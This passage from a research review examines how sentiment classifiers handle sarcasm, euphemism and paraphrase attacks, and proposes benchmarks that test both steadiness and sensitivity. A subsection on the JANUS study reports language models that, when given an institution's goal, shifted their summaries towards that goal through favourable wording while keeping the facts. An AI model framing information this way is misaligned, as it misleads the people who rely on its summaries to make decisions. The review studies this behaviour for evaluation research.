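Some evidence suggests that models judge sarcasm less accurately than other aspects of tone. Song and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 performed roughly at human level on sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm. The January 2026 paper cites *SarcasmBench* (2024), in which eleven large models did worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller models trained for the task. Abu Farha and colleagues cite an earlier competition in which sentiment programs were significantly less accurate on sarcastic tweets than on others. These models are all old by late 2026, and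 the strongest current ones may do much better.

The best English program in the 2022 competition scored 0.605, close to the 0.616 that Oprea and Magdy's readers achieved, but comparing the two scores can mislead because the texts were different. The readers judged tweets that people had posted for their own reasons, while the competition's test texts came from people who wrote sarcasm on request. Texts written on request probably contain more obvious signs of sarcasm.

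Shroff looked at a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. Its average confidence was 0.741 on 867 tweets that their authors considered sarcastic and 0.770 on 2,601 others. With so many tweets, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shroff concludes that the classifier's confidence reflects its uncertainty about irony.

The difference in confidence is too small to be very useful, though. Shroff's test statistic implies that the classifier is less confident about a random sarcastic tweet than a random non-sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. Shroff improved accuracy on Yelp reviews by setting aside those with a confidence below 0.6. If the confidence scores are roughly bell-shaped, the same rule would set aside about 20% of the sarcastic tweets and 16% of the others, so most of the sarcastic tweets would remain.

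The figures also don't show how often the classifier was wrong, because the tweets have no sentiment labels. Shroff had a small language model judge 300 of the tweets ten times each, to see whether inconsistent answers predict errors. With no labels to check against, Shroff had to treat the model's majority answer as correct, so a model that took sarcastic praise literally all ten times would be scored as right every time.

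Sentiment labels for ironic text have to come from readers who were asked about sentiment. Ghosh, Li and colleagues provided such labels in *Semeval-2015 task 11*, the first sentiment competition devoted entirely to figurative language. Crowdworkers labelled 8,000 training tweets and 4,000 test tweets containing irony, sarcasm or metaphor. In the call for participation, *TASK11 at SEMEVAL-2015*, Rosso (2014) explains that the labels run from −5 to +5 and are meant to capture how irony and metaphor affect a tweet's perceived sentiment.

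These labels record the sentiment readers perceived, so they are better for evaluating attacks than labels of what authors intended. Researchers can use them to show that a classifier misjudges ironic tweets, but not that irony caused the mistake, because the classifier might have misjudged a non-ironic version too. Testing that would require non-ironic versions of the tweets, rated by readers on the same scale. The 2022 data include non-ironic versions but not sentiment labels.

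### When an ironic rewrite counts as a success

The example of the forty workers can show which cases have a usable label. Suppose the task is to judge the writer's attitude, and the original is "It's awful that the manager fired forty workers". The classifier correctly calls the original negative, then calls each of these rewrites positive.

| Rewrite | What readers would probably say | Is the new answer an error? |
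|---|---|---|
| Great, the manager fired forty workers a week before Christmas. I feel sick. | nearly all see a complaint | yes |
| Great, the manager fired forty workers. | most see a complaint, some see approval | probably, but readers need to confirm it |
| The manager made an interesting decision about forty workers' jobs. | they disagree about whether it is a complaint | there is no clear label |
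| Great news from the manager: forty jobs cut and costs under control at last. | most see approval | no, even if the attacker meant it sarcastically |

The first rewrite adds a date and a feeling that the original did not mention, but it still supports a claim of success against a sentiment classifier, because attitude is what matters for this task and the additions make it clearer. The third rewrite also loses a fact, since it no longer says that anyone was fired.

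The result for the second rewrite depends on how many readers must agree. If 70% of all readers would see the complaint, a majority of a five-person panel will label the rewrite "negative" about 84% of the time, but at least four of the five will do so only about 53% of the time. Requiring four would therefore often exclude this rewrite, even though most readers would see the complaint. A graded label would suit such a split better.

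A strict requirement also favours obvious irony, which models probably handle best. A classifier that correctly classifies nearly all the ironic rewrites that meet the requirement may still fail on subtler ones that most readers understand. A looser requirement includes those, but it also includes more texts like the tweet about the book signing, where the classifier's "mistake" is reading the author's words literally.

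## Euphemism and softened bad news

A euphemism refers to something unpleasant in milder words, and a dysphemism refers to it in harsher ones. *Recognizing Euphemisms and Dysphemisms Using Sentiment Analysis* (Felt and Riloff, 2020) gives "passed away" as a euphemism for dying and "croaked" as a dysphemism. In the example of the forty workers, "let go" is a euphemism for "fired", and "axed" would be a dysphemism.

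Euphemism is harder to score than irony. Once readers see that "Great" is ironic, "positive" is clearly the wrong label. A reader who recognises that "let go" means "fired" knows what happened but may still find the sentence milder, which is probably why the writer chose the phrase. If a classifier scores the sentence as less negative, its score may match the reader's judgement.

A classifier can also give a euphemism too much weight. Felt and Riloff point out that vomiting is unpleasant however gently it is described, so a euphemism for something bad may still be negative. A classifier that switches to "neutral" may have detected a real change of tone but overestimated its size.

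### Milder words and different facts

Felt and Riloff collected 465 words and phrases for firing, lying and stealing, mostly from news articles. Three people rated each one from 1 (most dysphemistic) to 5 (most euphemistic), with 3 as neutral. When the researchers grouped the ratings into three categories, the average kappa between raters was 0.70 to 0.74, about twice the kappa for Oprea and Magdy's readers of sarcasm.

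The table gives some of the ratings for firing. The last column is an estimate of what else would change if the phrase replaced "fired" in a news story.

| Phrase | Average rating | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| ax | 1.00 | nothing |
| fire | 3.00 | (the plain term) |
| dismiss | 3.33 | nothing |
| downsize | 4.00 | the company is shrinking |
| furlough | 4.66 | the workers may come back |
| retire | 5.00 | the workers may have chosen to leave |

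The mildest phrases change the facts as well as the tone. Felt and Riloff deliberately included near-synonyms because euphemisms often stretch the meaning of what they replace. If an attacker picks the softest phrase available, the model's prediction may therefore flip because the rewrite describes a different event.

A rating of 3 means that a phrase is the ordinary way to name the event, not that its sentiment is neutral. The raters treated "fire" as the ordinary word, while Nielsen's list scores "fired" at −2 because the event is bad. Sentiment lists predicted the ratings poorly. The best combinations of lists reached average F1 scores of 0.38 to 0.40, where random guessing would score about 0.33. Analysing the sentences around each phrase raised this to 0.47 for lying and 0.43 for stealing, but lowered it for firing. A list of pleasant and unpleasant words recognised almost none of the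 euphemisms for firing (F1 of 0.05). "Downsize" is milder than "fire" but still not pleasant, and a list that scores words separately can't make that comparison.

### Putting the blunt word back

Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, measured how much a euphemism lowers a classifier's negative score. They collected passages from American websites that contained "potentially euphemistic terms", so called because many also have a literal use. "Between jobs", for example, can mean unemployed or choosing between two job offers. They scored each passage with RoBERTa models trained on tweets, replaced the euphemism with its blunt meaning (such as "low-income" with "poor"), and scored it again.

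The negative score rose by 54.6% on average and the offensiveness score by 30.0%. These are relative changes, so they don't show how often the classifier changed its answer. A rise from 10% to 15% would leave the answer as it was, while a rise from 40% to 62% would probably change it. The effect also varied widely between terms. Replacing "between jobs" more than tripled the negative score, but replacing "armed conflict" raised it by only 3%, and replacing "dismissed" lowered it by 8%. Some of these figures are based on very few passages, since the corpus has only 7 euphemistic uses of "between jobs" and 13 of "dismissed".

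Nobody rated the sentiment of the two versions, so the experiment shows that RoBERTa responds to euphemisms but not whether it responds as much as readers do. The classifier would be over-sensitive if readers found the blunt passages only slightly more negative, and under-sensitive if they found them much more negative.

Gavidia and colleagues did ask five annotators whether the terms in 500 passages were euphemistic. The annotators agreed 72% of the time, and the reported reliability score (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415) implies that chance alone would have produced about 52%. Their written interpretations suggest three reasons for the disagreement:

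- They understood the term differently. Some took "freedom fighter" to mean a person who fights for freedom, and one took it to mean a person who uses violence for political ends.
- The term was already the usual one in its field. "Venereal disease" may be a polite substitute or just what doctors call it.
- They agreed on the meaning but not on whether the term softened it. Everyone read "overweight" as "fat", but they did not all call it a euphemism.

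These disagreements affect tests of a sentiment classifier differently. If people disagree about what "freedom fighter" means, they disagree about the literal content, so the rewrite may have changed the facts. People who disagree about "overweight" accept the facts and differ only about tone, which a graded sentiment label could record. The tester doesn't need to decide whether a phrase counts as a euphemism.

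A euphemism's sentiment label can also go out of date as usage changes, even though the text stays the same. Felt and Riloff describe the "euphemism treadmill", in which a polite term becomes offensive and a new one replaces it, as happened to "mentally retarded".

Programs trained to recognise euphemisms do better than sentiment lists. *TEDB System Description to a Shared Task on Euphemism Detection 2022* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.816 for a system built on RoBERTa. Earlier training on sentiment or offensive language tended to improve results, while earlier training on sarcasm made them worse, which fits the idea that irony and euphemism are different problems. Tiwari (2022) compared four methods and found that a fine-tuned language model scored highest, at 0.74, beating methods that looked for a difference in sentiment between a phrase and a blunter paraphrase. Current models would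 probably score higher, but even perfect detection wouldn't show how negative a softened sentence is. Euphemism has had less attention than irony, and it isn't among the eight tasks in Song and colleagues' survey of subjective language.

### Headwinds and speed bumps

Companies have a financial reason to soften bad news. *Stiff Business Headwinds and Uncharted Economic Waters* (Suslava, 2021) studies the euphemisms executives use when they present results to analysts on quarterly earnings calls. "We hit some speed bumps" means the company missed its targets, and "we continue to rightsize our business" means it is laying people off. In 2018, General Motors said it would "unallocate" some of its car plants, meaning it planned to close them.

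Suslava took phrases from two dictionaries of euphemisms and from 100 transcripts, and had 12 investment professionals confirm her selection. She left out ten words, such as "disappointing", that were already on a standard list of negative financial words, so software that counts only the words on that list will miss most of what she counted. Suslava's list also includes some phrases that hardly soften anything, such as "bloodbath", "nightmare" and "fall off a cliff".

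Suslava then searched 78,115 calls by 3,183 American companies between 2002 and 2016 for euphemisms, and compared the companies' later share prices with those of similar companies. She controlled for the earnings and for the number of positive and negative words in the call. The table shows the difference in returns, in percentage points, between the 25% of calls with the most euphemisms and the 25% with the fewest. She also split the calls by how many other companies reported on the same day.

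| Calls on the same day | Three days around the call | Until the next earnings report |
|---|---|---|
| All days | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| Fewest | −0.79 | +0.21 |
| Second fewest | −0.98 | −0.34 |
| Second most | −0.91 | −1.37 |
| Most | −1.03 | −1.18 |

Prices fell at once, so investors recognised euphemisms as bad news. But prices kept falling for months, so the first reaction was too small. If the two declines together measure the full effect, investors reacted to a little over half of it immediately (0.92 out of 1.61 points). The delay appeared only on busy days. On quieter days, neither later change differs clearly from zero, which suggests investors can work out what a euphemism means when they have time.

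Suslava's data don't rule out an equal effect for managers' and analysts' euphemisms, though she concludes that investors under-react only to those used by managers, who have a motive to soften bad news. In the question-and-answer part of the calls, the later decline was 0.50 points for managers' euphemisms and 0.04 for analysts'. But the estimate for analysts is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from a decline of about 0.9 points to a rise of 0.8.

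She also reports that euphemisms soften the market's reaction when a company earns less than analysts expected. Her estimates imply that, among these companies, heavy users of euphemisms still had returns about 0.86 points lower than light users around the call, compared with 1.01 points lower among other companies. The softening is the 0.15-point difference between these gaps.

None of the calls in the data has both a plain and a softened version, so the study can't prove that the wording caused the delay. Managers may use more euphemisms when they expect trouble that the accounts don't yet show, and prices may then fall later because that trouble arrives. An experiment with two versions of the same announcement would distinguish between these explanations.

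### Writing for software

The standard list that Suslava used for comparison comes from Loughran and McDonald (2011), who built it because general word lists work badly on financial text. They sorted companies by the proportion of negative words in their annual reports. When they counted those words with a general list from Harvard, the proportion had no clear relation to stock returns around the filing date, but with their own list the relation was strong. Investment firms and researchers later used their list widely in software.

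Companies could read the list too. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, examined about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports filed between 2003 and 2016. They estimated how much of each company's readership was software by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched more than 50 companies' filings in a day. Up to 2010, the use of negative words followed similar trends at companies with many and few such downloads. After the list appeared in 2011, companies with many machine downloads cut their use of its words relative to the others. They did not make a similar cut in words classed as negative only on the Harvard list.

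That contrast is good evidence that companies were writing for the software. If their business had simply improved, we would expect them to use fewer negative words of both kinds. The effect was stronger in companies that would soon need to raise money and weaker in those at greater risk of lawsuits. In a later version of the study, Cao and colleagues (2023) found similarly that after BERT's release in 2018, the negative sentiment it measured fell more in the reports of companies whose investors used AI.

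This is a real case of the attack on word lists that Leippold simulated with GPT-3, carried out by companies choosing words for their own reports. As with Leippold's rewrites, a lower negative score may measure the tone correctly while understating how bad the news is. Cao and colleagues measured the words and the software's scores but not readers' judgments, so they can't show whether the reports also sound milder to people.

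The result for BERT is especially ambiguous. BERT has no public list of words to avoid, so a company would have to test drafts on it or a similar program. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments do this. But BERT also uses context, so a lower score is more likely to reflect a change that people would also notice.

### Models that soften true facts

Language models can also soften bad news themselves. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models present the same facts differently when an institution wants a particular result. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a person facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and lists three facts in favour and three against. The model summarises the scenario for that person under two prompts. One asks for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gives the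 model a role in the institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but doesn't tell it to mislead anyone.

Giannouris and colleagues compared the two summaries on five measures: which facts each one included, how much space it gave them, which came first, whether it preserved the numbers, and how favourably the wording presented each fact. For the last measure, a judge scored every mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" would score 1, although the number is correct.

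| Model | Change in facts included | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.004 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek v4 (Thinking) | 0.002 | 0.305 |

The models hardly ever left out unfavourable facts more often than favourable ones, but all twelve versions tested shifted their wording towards the goal. A change of 0.196 means that about one fact in five, or roughly one per summary, moved from neutral to favourable wording. A program that checked only whether all six facts were present would usually find nothing wrong.

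The wording score combines softened drawbacks with exaggerated benefits, so it doesn't measure euphemism alone. It also doesn't measure how the summaries affect readers. "Just $8,900" might persuade one person and make another suspicious. Still, the summaries could nearly serve as a test of tone, because they come in pairs that mostly contain the same facts. Readers could judge both versions, and a classifier that estimates whether the decision suits the person should give the same answer for each.

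The result also matters for attacks that use language models to write paraphrases. If the prompt reveals what the user hopes to achieve, the model may soften the text without being told to.

### Whose reading sets the label

Most tests of sentiment classifiers use labels from human readers, so they can't detect a mistake that the readers and the classifier share. Suppose a company says on an earnings call that it faces "headwinds", and hurried investors and a classifier both treat a serious problem as minor. The classifier would match its human labels, and the test would record no error. Investors who bought the shares before the price had finished falling would lose money. A classifier trained to predict the price on the day of the call would learn to under-react in the same way.

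An alternative is to label a call by what happened later. This works for a plain fact, such as whether the company cut jobs, but not for the sentiment of a single call, because too many other things affect the share price. Suslava's calculation for the months after a call included euphemisms and more than a dozen other factors, yet explained only 1.6% of the variation in returns. Price falls across thousands of calls could reveal a general tendency to under-react, but they can't show that a classifier misread any one call.

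Experts are a better choice when the question is what the news means for investors. They know that "rightsizing" means layoffs, and Suslava's results for quiet days suggest that informed readers can judge euphemisms well if they aren't in a hurry. Software doesn't get tired on busy days, so there is no reason to judge it against readers who do. The experts should have time to read the passage, and some should see a plain version instead, so the tester can check whether the euphemism influenced them too.

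An expert may even react more negatively to the softened version. A manager who says "headwinds" instead of giving a figure may be hiding something, and the immediate fall in prices suggests that investors suspect this. A classifier that rates the euphemism as more negative could then be right. As with the shop's "75% lean" label, though, the wording isn't evidence of concealment if a researcher chose it to test the classifier.

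Ordinary readers are the right judges of how a text sounds to the public. A newspaper that wants to know whether an announcement seems harsh should ask people like its own readers rather than 12 investment professionals. Ordinary readers' judgments would also show whether a summary like those in JANUS makes a product seem safer than a neutral summary of the same facts would.

Suppose a company changes "We are still laying off workers" to "We continue to rightsize our business", and a classifier that correctly labeled the original negative labels the new version neutral.

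| What the classifier should judge | Whose reading counts | Is "neutral" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| How harsh the wording is | ordinary readers | not if they also find it neutral |
| Whether the news is bad for the workers | anyone who knows what "rightsize" means | yes |
| Whether the news is bad for the share price | experts with time to read it | yes, if they still expect the price to fall |

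The choice is hardest when the software is supposed to protect people from misleading text. If a softened loan offer reassures most borrowers, a classifier that scores it as reassuring predicts their reaction correctly but doesn't warn them about the cost. A developer who wants a warning needs labels from people who understand the loan's terms, and can use the borrowers' ratings to find the offers where a warning would help most.

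## Benchmarks that test both steadiness and sensitivity

A classifier that answers "negative" to every text has an attack success rate of zero, because no paraphrase can change its answer. A benchmark that only counts changed answers would therefore rank it above every useful model. A benchmark needs some texts whose right answer isn't "negative" to expose this classifier, and it also needs rewrites that change the right answer to measure under-sensitivity more generally.

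### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language software by checking many small behaviours separately, as engineers do with other programs. A minimum functionality test uses short sentences with known labels, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary". An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test changes something that should matter, such as by adding "You are lame" to the tweet, and checks which way the sentiment score moves.

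Invariance and directional tests are easy to create because they need no labelled text. But a model fails the directional tests for sentiment only if its score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. This leniency is reasonable because a tweet that already contains "your service sucks" can hardly become more negative, though it also means that a model whose score never moves always passes.

The table compares the failure rates of three commercial sentiment programs, which Ribeiro and colleagues tested in November 2019, with those of a classifier that always answers "negative". The classifier's rates, in the last column, follow from the rules of each test.

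| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name; the answer should stay | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Add praise; the score should not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Add an insult; the score should not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"; should be negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
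| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"; should be positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |

The useless classifier, which always answers "negative", beats all three programs on the first four tests. Only sentences with a label other than "negative" can expose it.

Directional tests can be stricter than this. Some of CheckList's tests for spotting duplicate questions require a particular new answer. If "England" is changed to "Turkey" in one of two matching questions about population, the model must no longer label them duplicates. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's ways of altering text to large language models, so the method has outlasted the programs in the table.

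### Reviews edited to reverse the verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit whole IMDb reviews so that the correct sentiment label changed to its opposite, without making unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others turned praise into sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words like "deep" and "realistic".

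A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 of the original reviews, correctly classified 80.0% of other originals but only 51.0% of edited ones, no better than guessing. It had learned that words like "romantic" suggest a good review and "horror" a bad one, and the editors had no reason to change those words. BERT's accuracy, after training on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Adding edited reviews to the training data raised the simple classifier's accuracy on edited reviews to 87.3%.

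*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used researchers instead of crowdworkers to make the edits. A contrast set is a test example plus small variations on it, most of which have a different right answer. The researchers made the edits without looking at any model's output, so that the edits wouldn't reflect one model's quirks. For IMDb, they reversed the verdict of 488 reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. On a sample, researchers who hadn't made the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't confusing.

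Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the model is right about both versions. BERT's was 77.8%, while a classifier that always answers "negative" would score zero. In nearly all of the other 22% of pairs, BERT must have been right about exactly one version, because if it had often been wrong about both, its consistency would have been higher for the same two accuracies. The two versions have opposite labels, so BERT gave both the same answer in those pairs.

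Contrast sets have the opposite weakness to invariance tests, because they don't detect models that are too sensitive to wording. A model that classified every original review correctly and switched its answer whenever any word changed would have perfect consistency on these reviews. The edits also reverse the opinion instead of adjusting the tone. For example, one edit changes a film that "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" into one that creates a deep connection. BERT could therefore pass this test without distinguishing "terrible" from "disappointing".

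Results also depend on who edits the reviews. Kaushik and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 19,000 reviews, and it scored 88.3% on the crowdworkers' edits. Gardner and colleagues' similarly trained classifier scored about four points lower on the researchers' edits.

### AdvGLUE and its label checks

AdvGLUE uses rewrites that fooled a model but should not change the right answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews. To check the automatically generated rewrites, they hired crowdworkers who had labelled at least 17 of 20 practice examples correctly. Five of these workers labelled each rewrite, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original's label.

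On the film reviews, the average attack success rate fell from 63.48% to 6.47% after all the checks. Across the tasks, Wang and colleagues discarded 60–80% of the adversarial examples before any annotator saw them, because the rewrite changed more than 15% of the words or failed to fool two other models as well. Their breakdown therefore doesn't support their conclusion that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. A rewrite that fools only BERT can still expose a real error in BERT, so the 6.47% isn't a valid success rate.

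Of the rewrites that reached annotators, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20–30% failed because they agreed on a new label. The remaining 30–50% survived, close to the half of attacked sentiment texts that kept their label when Asthana and colleagues checked them.

The agreement rule removes most wrong labels, but it also removes texts on which readers reasonably differ, such as subtle irony. Because the label check keeps only rewrites with the original label, the benchmark can't show whether a model responds when the sentiment changes. If half the film reviews in the test are negative, the always-"negative" classifier would score about 50%, higher than the large version of BERT, which scored 33.0% because Wang and colleagues had selected examples that fooled models like it.

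### Training for steadiness alone

A benchmark that rewards only steadiness also encourages developers to train models that ignore real differences. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. Developers usually train a model to keep its answer for every input within some distance of the original. This is safe only if the distance agrees with people's labels, so that for any input x,

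d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever y(x₁) = y(x) and y(x₂) ≠ y(x).

In words, everything with the same label as x must be closer to x than anything with a different label. The sentence encoder that many text attacks use fails this condition, since it puts "This movie is so good" slightly closer to "so bad" than to "so tasty". If a developer trains the model to keep its answer within a distance that includes "so tasty", that distance also includes "so bad", and the model learns to ignore a reversal in sentiment. A distance short enough to exclude "so bad" also excludes "so tasty".

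Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that meets the condition is as hard as solving the original task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new text by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example. A similarity filter that always ranked sentiment-preserving rewrites above the others would therefore be a perfect sentiment classifier and could replace the one under attack.

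They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. They altered the pictures by up to a fixed amount per pixel and asked 40 people which digits they saw. One model came with a mathematical proof that it would classify 87% of the test pictures correctly after any change within that limit. It kept the original label on 96% of 100 automatically altered pictures but agreed with people on only 63%, because many of the pictures now showed a different digit. It agreed with people on 12% of 50 pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand.

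The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer never changed. Other models built to resist small changes had the same weakness. On automatically altered pictures that people read as a new digit, five such models agreed with people 8% to 27% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary model. All six correctly classified about 99% of unaltered digits, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

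In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off in language. They call a model's error "fickle" (over-sensitive) when its answer changes but the correct label doesn't, and "obstinate" (under-sensitive) when the correct label changes but its answer doesn't. They replaced words with synonyms to provoke fickle errors, and replaced a single word with its opposite to provoke obstinate ones. In one example, BERT classified a sentence about employers driving as implying a second sentence, and its answer stayed the same after "employers" in the second sentence was changed to "employee".

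They then trained models on texts with random synonym swaps, a standard defence. The table shows results for MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and training | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
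| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, synonym swaps | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

A benchmark made up only of synonym attacks would rank models trained on synonym swaps first, although they are the most likely to keep their prediction when an antonym swap changes the meaning. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changes, so it wouldn't reveal this problem either. Chen, Ji and Evans propose "balanced" training, which teaches the model to represent a synonym version close to the original and an antonym version far from it. This loses more than half of the protection against synonym attacks but makes antonym attacks much less successful than they are against an ordinary model.

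The figures for obstinate errors depend on the label changing when a word is replaced with its antonym, which the researchers mostly assumed. They give a counterexample in which someone calls the weather great and suggests going out. Replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't change whether the speaker is proposing outdoor activities. The researchers chose tasks in which such exceptions should be uncommon, and sentiment wasn't one of them. In sentiment tasks, an antonym often reverses the label, but readers would still need to label examples with softer replacements, such as "tolerable" for "good".

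### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are now several years old, and current ones answer simple questions far more reliably, but they can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

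Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But a user who asks similar questions all day experiences the same drop. The scoring rule also suits sentiment tests because it rewards answers that are consistently right, not just consistent, so a model that always answered "four" would do badly.

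The exam contains no sentiment task, and 73% of the wrong answers involved pictures, so its results can't show how often a current model misjudges a softened complaint. Its questions also have clear right answers, whereas people judge sentiment inconsistently, and a sentiment test has to allow for that.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how people and models answer surveys, and models are meant to match people's consistency across paraphrases rather than exceed it. On a set of questions about values, people's answers agreed across paraphrases about 85% of the time. One model's answers agreed about 90% of the time, and eight other models' answers agreed 100% of the time. An invariance test would give those eight full marks, but this benchmark counts them as further from human behaviour than the model at 90%.

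The same benchmark compares the size of shifts in people's and models' answers. When a question about attention to politics listed its answers in reverse order, the share of people choosing a particular answer fell by about 4.4 percentage points. Compared with people, a Mistral model reacted too much to the order, with a drop of about 10.6 points, and an OpenAI model reacted too little, with a drop of 0.3 points.

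A model that simulates survey respondents should arguably copy this weakness, while a sentiment classifier has no reason to. But if word order affects how people read a text's attitude, the classifier should reflect that. Comparing shifts is useful in both cases, provided that the people answered the question the model is supposed to answer.

Some new tests still check only for steadiness. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) measures whether a model abandons a position when the user raises a philosophical argument, for instance that no stable self exists to hold values. Across eight model configurations, the share of the 90 questions on which the model gave way ranged from 23.3% to 86.7%. None of the test's three stages is meant to supply evidence that should change the answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Chun and Elkins avoided this problem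 in their loan and triage cases by including versions with changed evidence. For sentiment, WildFrame has labels from several readers for every rewrite, but its rewrites add new content, and it has no set of plain paraphrases with their own labels.

### A test with five rewrites per text

A better test would start from several hundred short texts and five rewrites of each, with each rewrite changing one thing. For every version, the model would rate the writer's attitude to the event from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive) and give the number of people who lost their jobs.

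| Version | Text | Should the attitude change? | Should the number change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Disgracefully, the manager fired forty workers. | | |
| Plain paraphrase | Disgracefully, forty workers were fired by the manager. | no | no |
| Tone change | The manager fired forty workers. | yes, to neutral | no |
| Irony | How kind of the manager to fire forty workers. | no | no |
| Euphemism | Disgracefully, the manager let forty workers go. | probably not | no |
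| Factual change | Disgracefully, the manager fired fourteen workers. | no | yes |

The last two columns show expected labels, and readers would decide the actual ones. The originals should include positive and neutral texts as well as negative ones, and the tone changes should go in both directions. Otherwise a model could do well by assuming that every rewrite is milder than its original. The sarcastic tweets that their authors rephrased for the 2022 competition could supply some of the ironic examples, once readers had confirmed which pairs keep the facts.

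Two groups of people would judge the texts. The first would see each original next to its rewrite and say only whether the facts are the same. The second would rate sentiment, and each reader would see only one version of any text, because a reader who has just rated the original may repeat that rating or exaggerate a small difference that the comparison makes obvious. Having readers rate the originals too would show how much they agree about unaltered texts.

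Each text should also have a sixth rewrite, a paraphrase that an attacker has picked from many because it changes the model's answer. Paraphrases found this way cause far more errors than ordinary ones, so the two error rates should be reported separately. The attacker's search also tends to pick paraphrases that have changed the sentiment, so readers must rate the sentiment of these paraphrases after the search.

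The test would produce three scores for each type of rewrite, counting only originals that the model got right:

- **Steadiness** is the share of rewrites with an unchanged human label on which the model keeps its answer.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of rewrites with a new human label on which the model switches to that label.
- **The gap** is the difference between the model's shift and people's shift, ignoring the sign. If m is the model's rating and h the average human rating, it is |(m(x′) − m(x)) − (h(x′) − h(x))|.

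Measuring steadiness and sensitivity requires clear labels, so both should be measured only on texts where, say, 80% of readers agree. The gap can also include texts with less agreement, because it uses average ratings. The valid success rate would cover attacked paraphrases.

### Three invented models

The made-up numbers in this table show why all three scores are necessary. The first model always answers "negative" at full strength. The second counts words, subtracting 1 for "disgracefully" and for "fire" or "fired", and adding 1 for "kind". The third is a careful but imperfect reader. Ratings below −0.5 count as negative, and those from −0.5 to +0.5 as neutral.

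| Version | People | Always "negative" | Word counter | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.6 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Plain paraphrase | −1.6 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Tone change | −0.2 | −2 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Irony | −1.3 | −2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Euphemism | −1.3 | −2 | −1 | −1.3 |
| Factual change | −1.5 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The human label changes only for the tone change, where it goes from negative to neutral. The models would therefore get these scores on attitude:

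| Score | Always "negative" | Word counter | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Sensitivity | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Average gap where the label held | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gap where the label changed | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The constant model and the careful reader score the same on steadiness alone. They score differently on sensitivity, but there the constant model and the word counter do equally badly on the tone change, since both still answer "negative". The word counter gets partial credit on the gap, because its rating moved 1.0 point when people's moved 1.4.

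Averaging the gap over all five rewrites would be misleading. The average is 0.42 for the constant model and 0.58 for the word counter, so the model that ignores the text scores better, because people's ratings hardly change on four of the five rewrites. Separating rewrites whose label stayed the same from those whose label changed fixes this problem, and reporting each type of rewrite shows that the word counter does worst on irony.

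On the question about numbers, only the factual change would expose a model that always answers "forty".

### Costs and weak points

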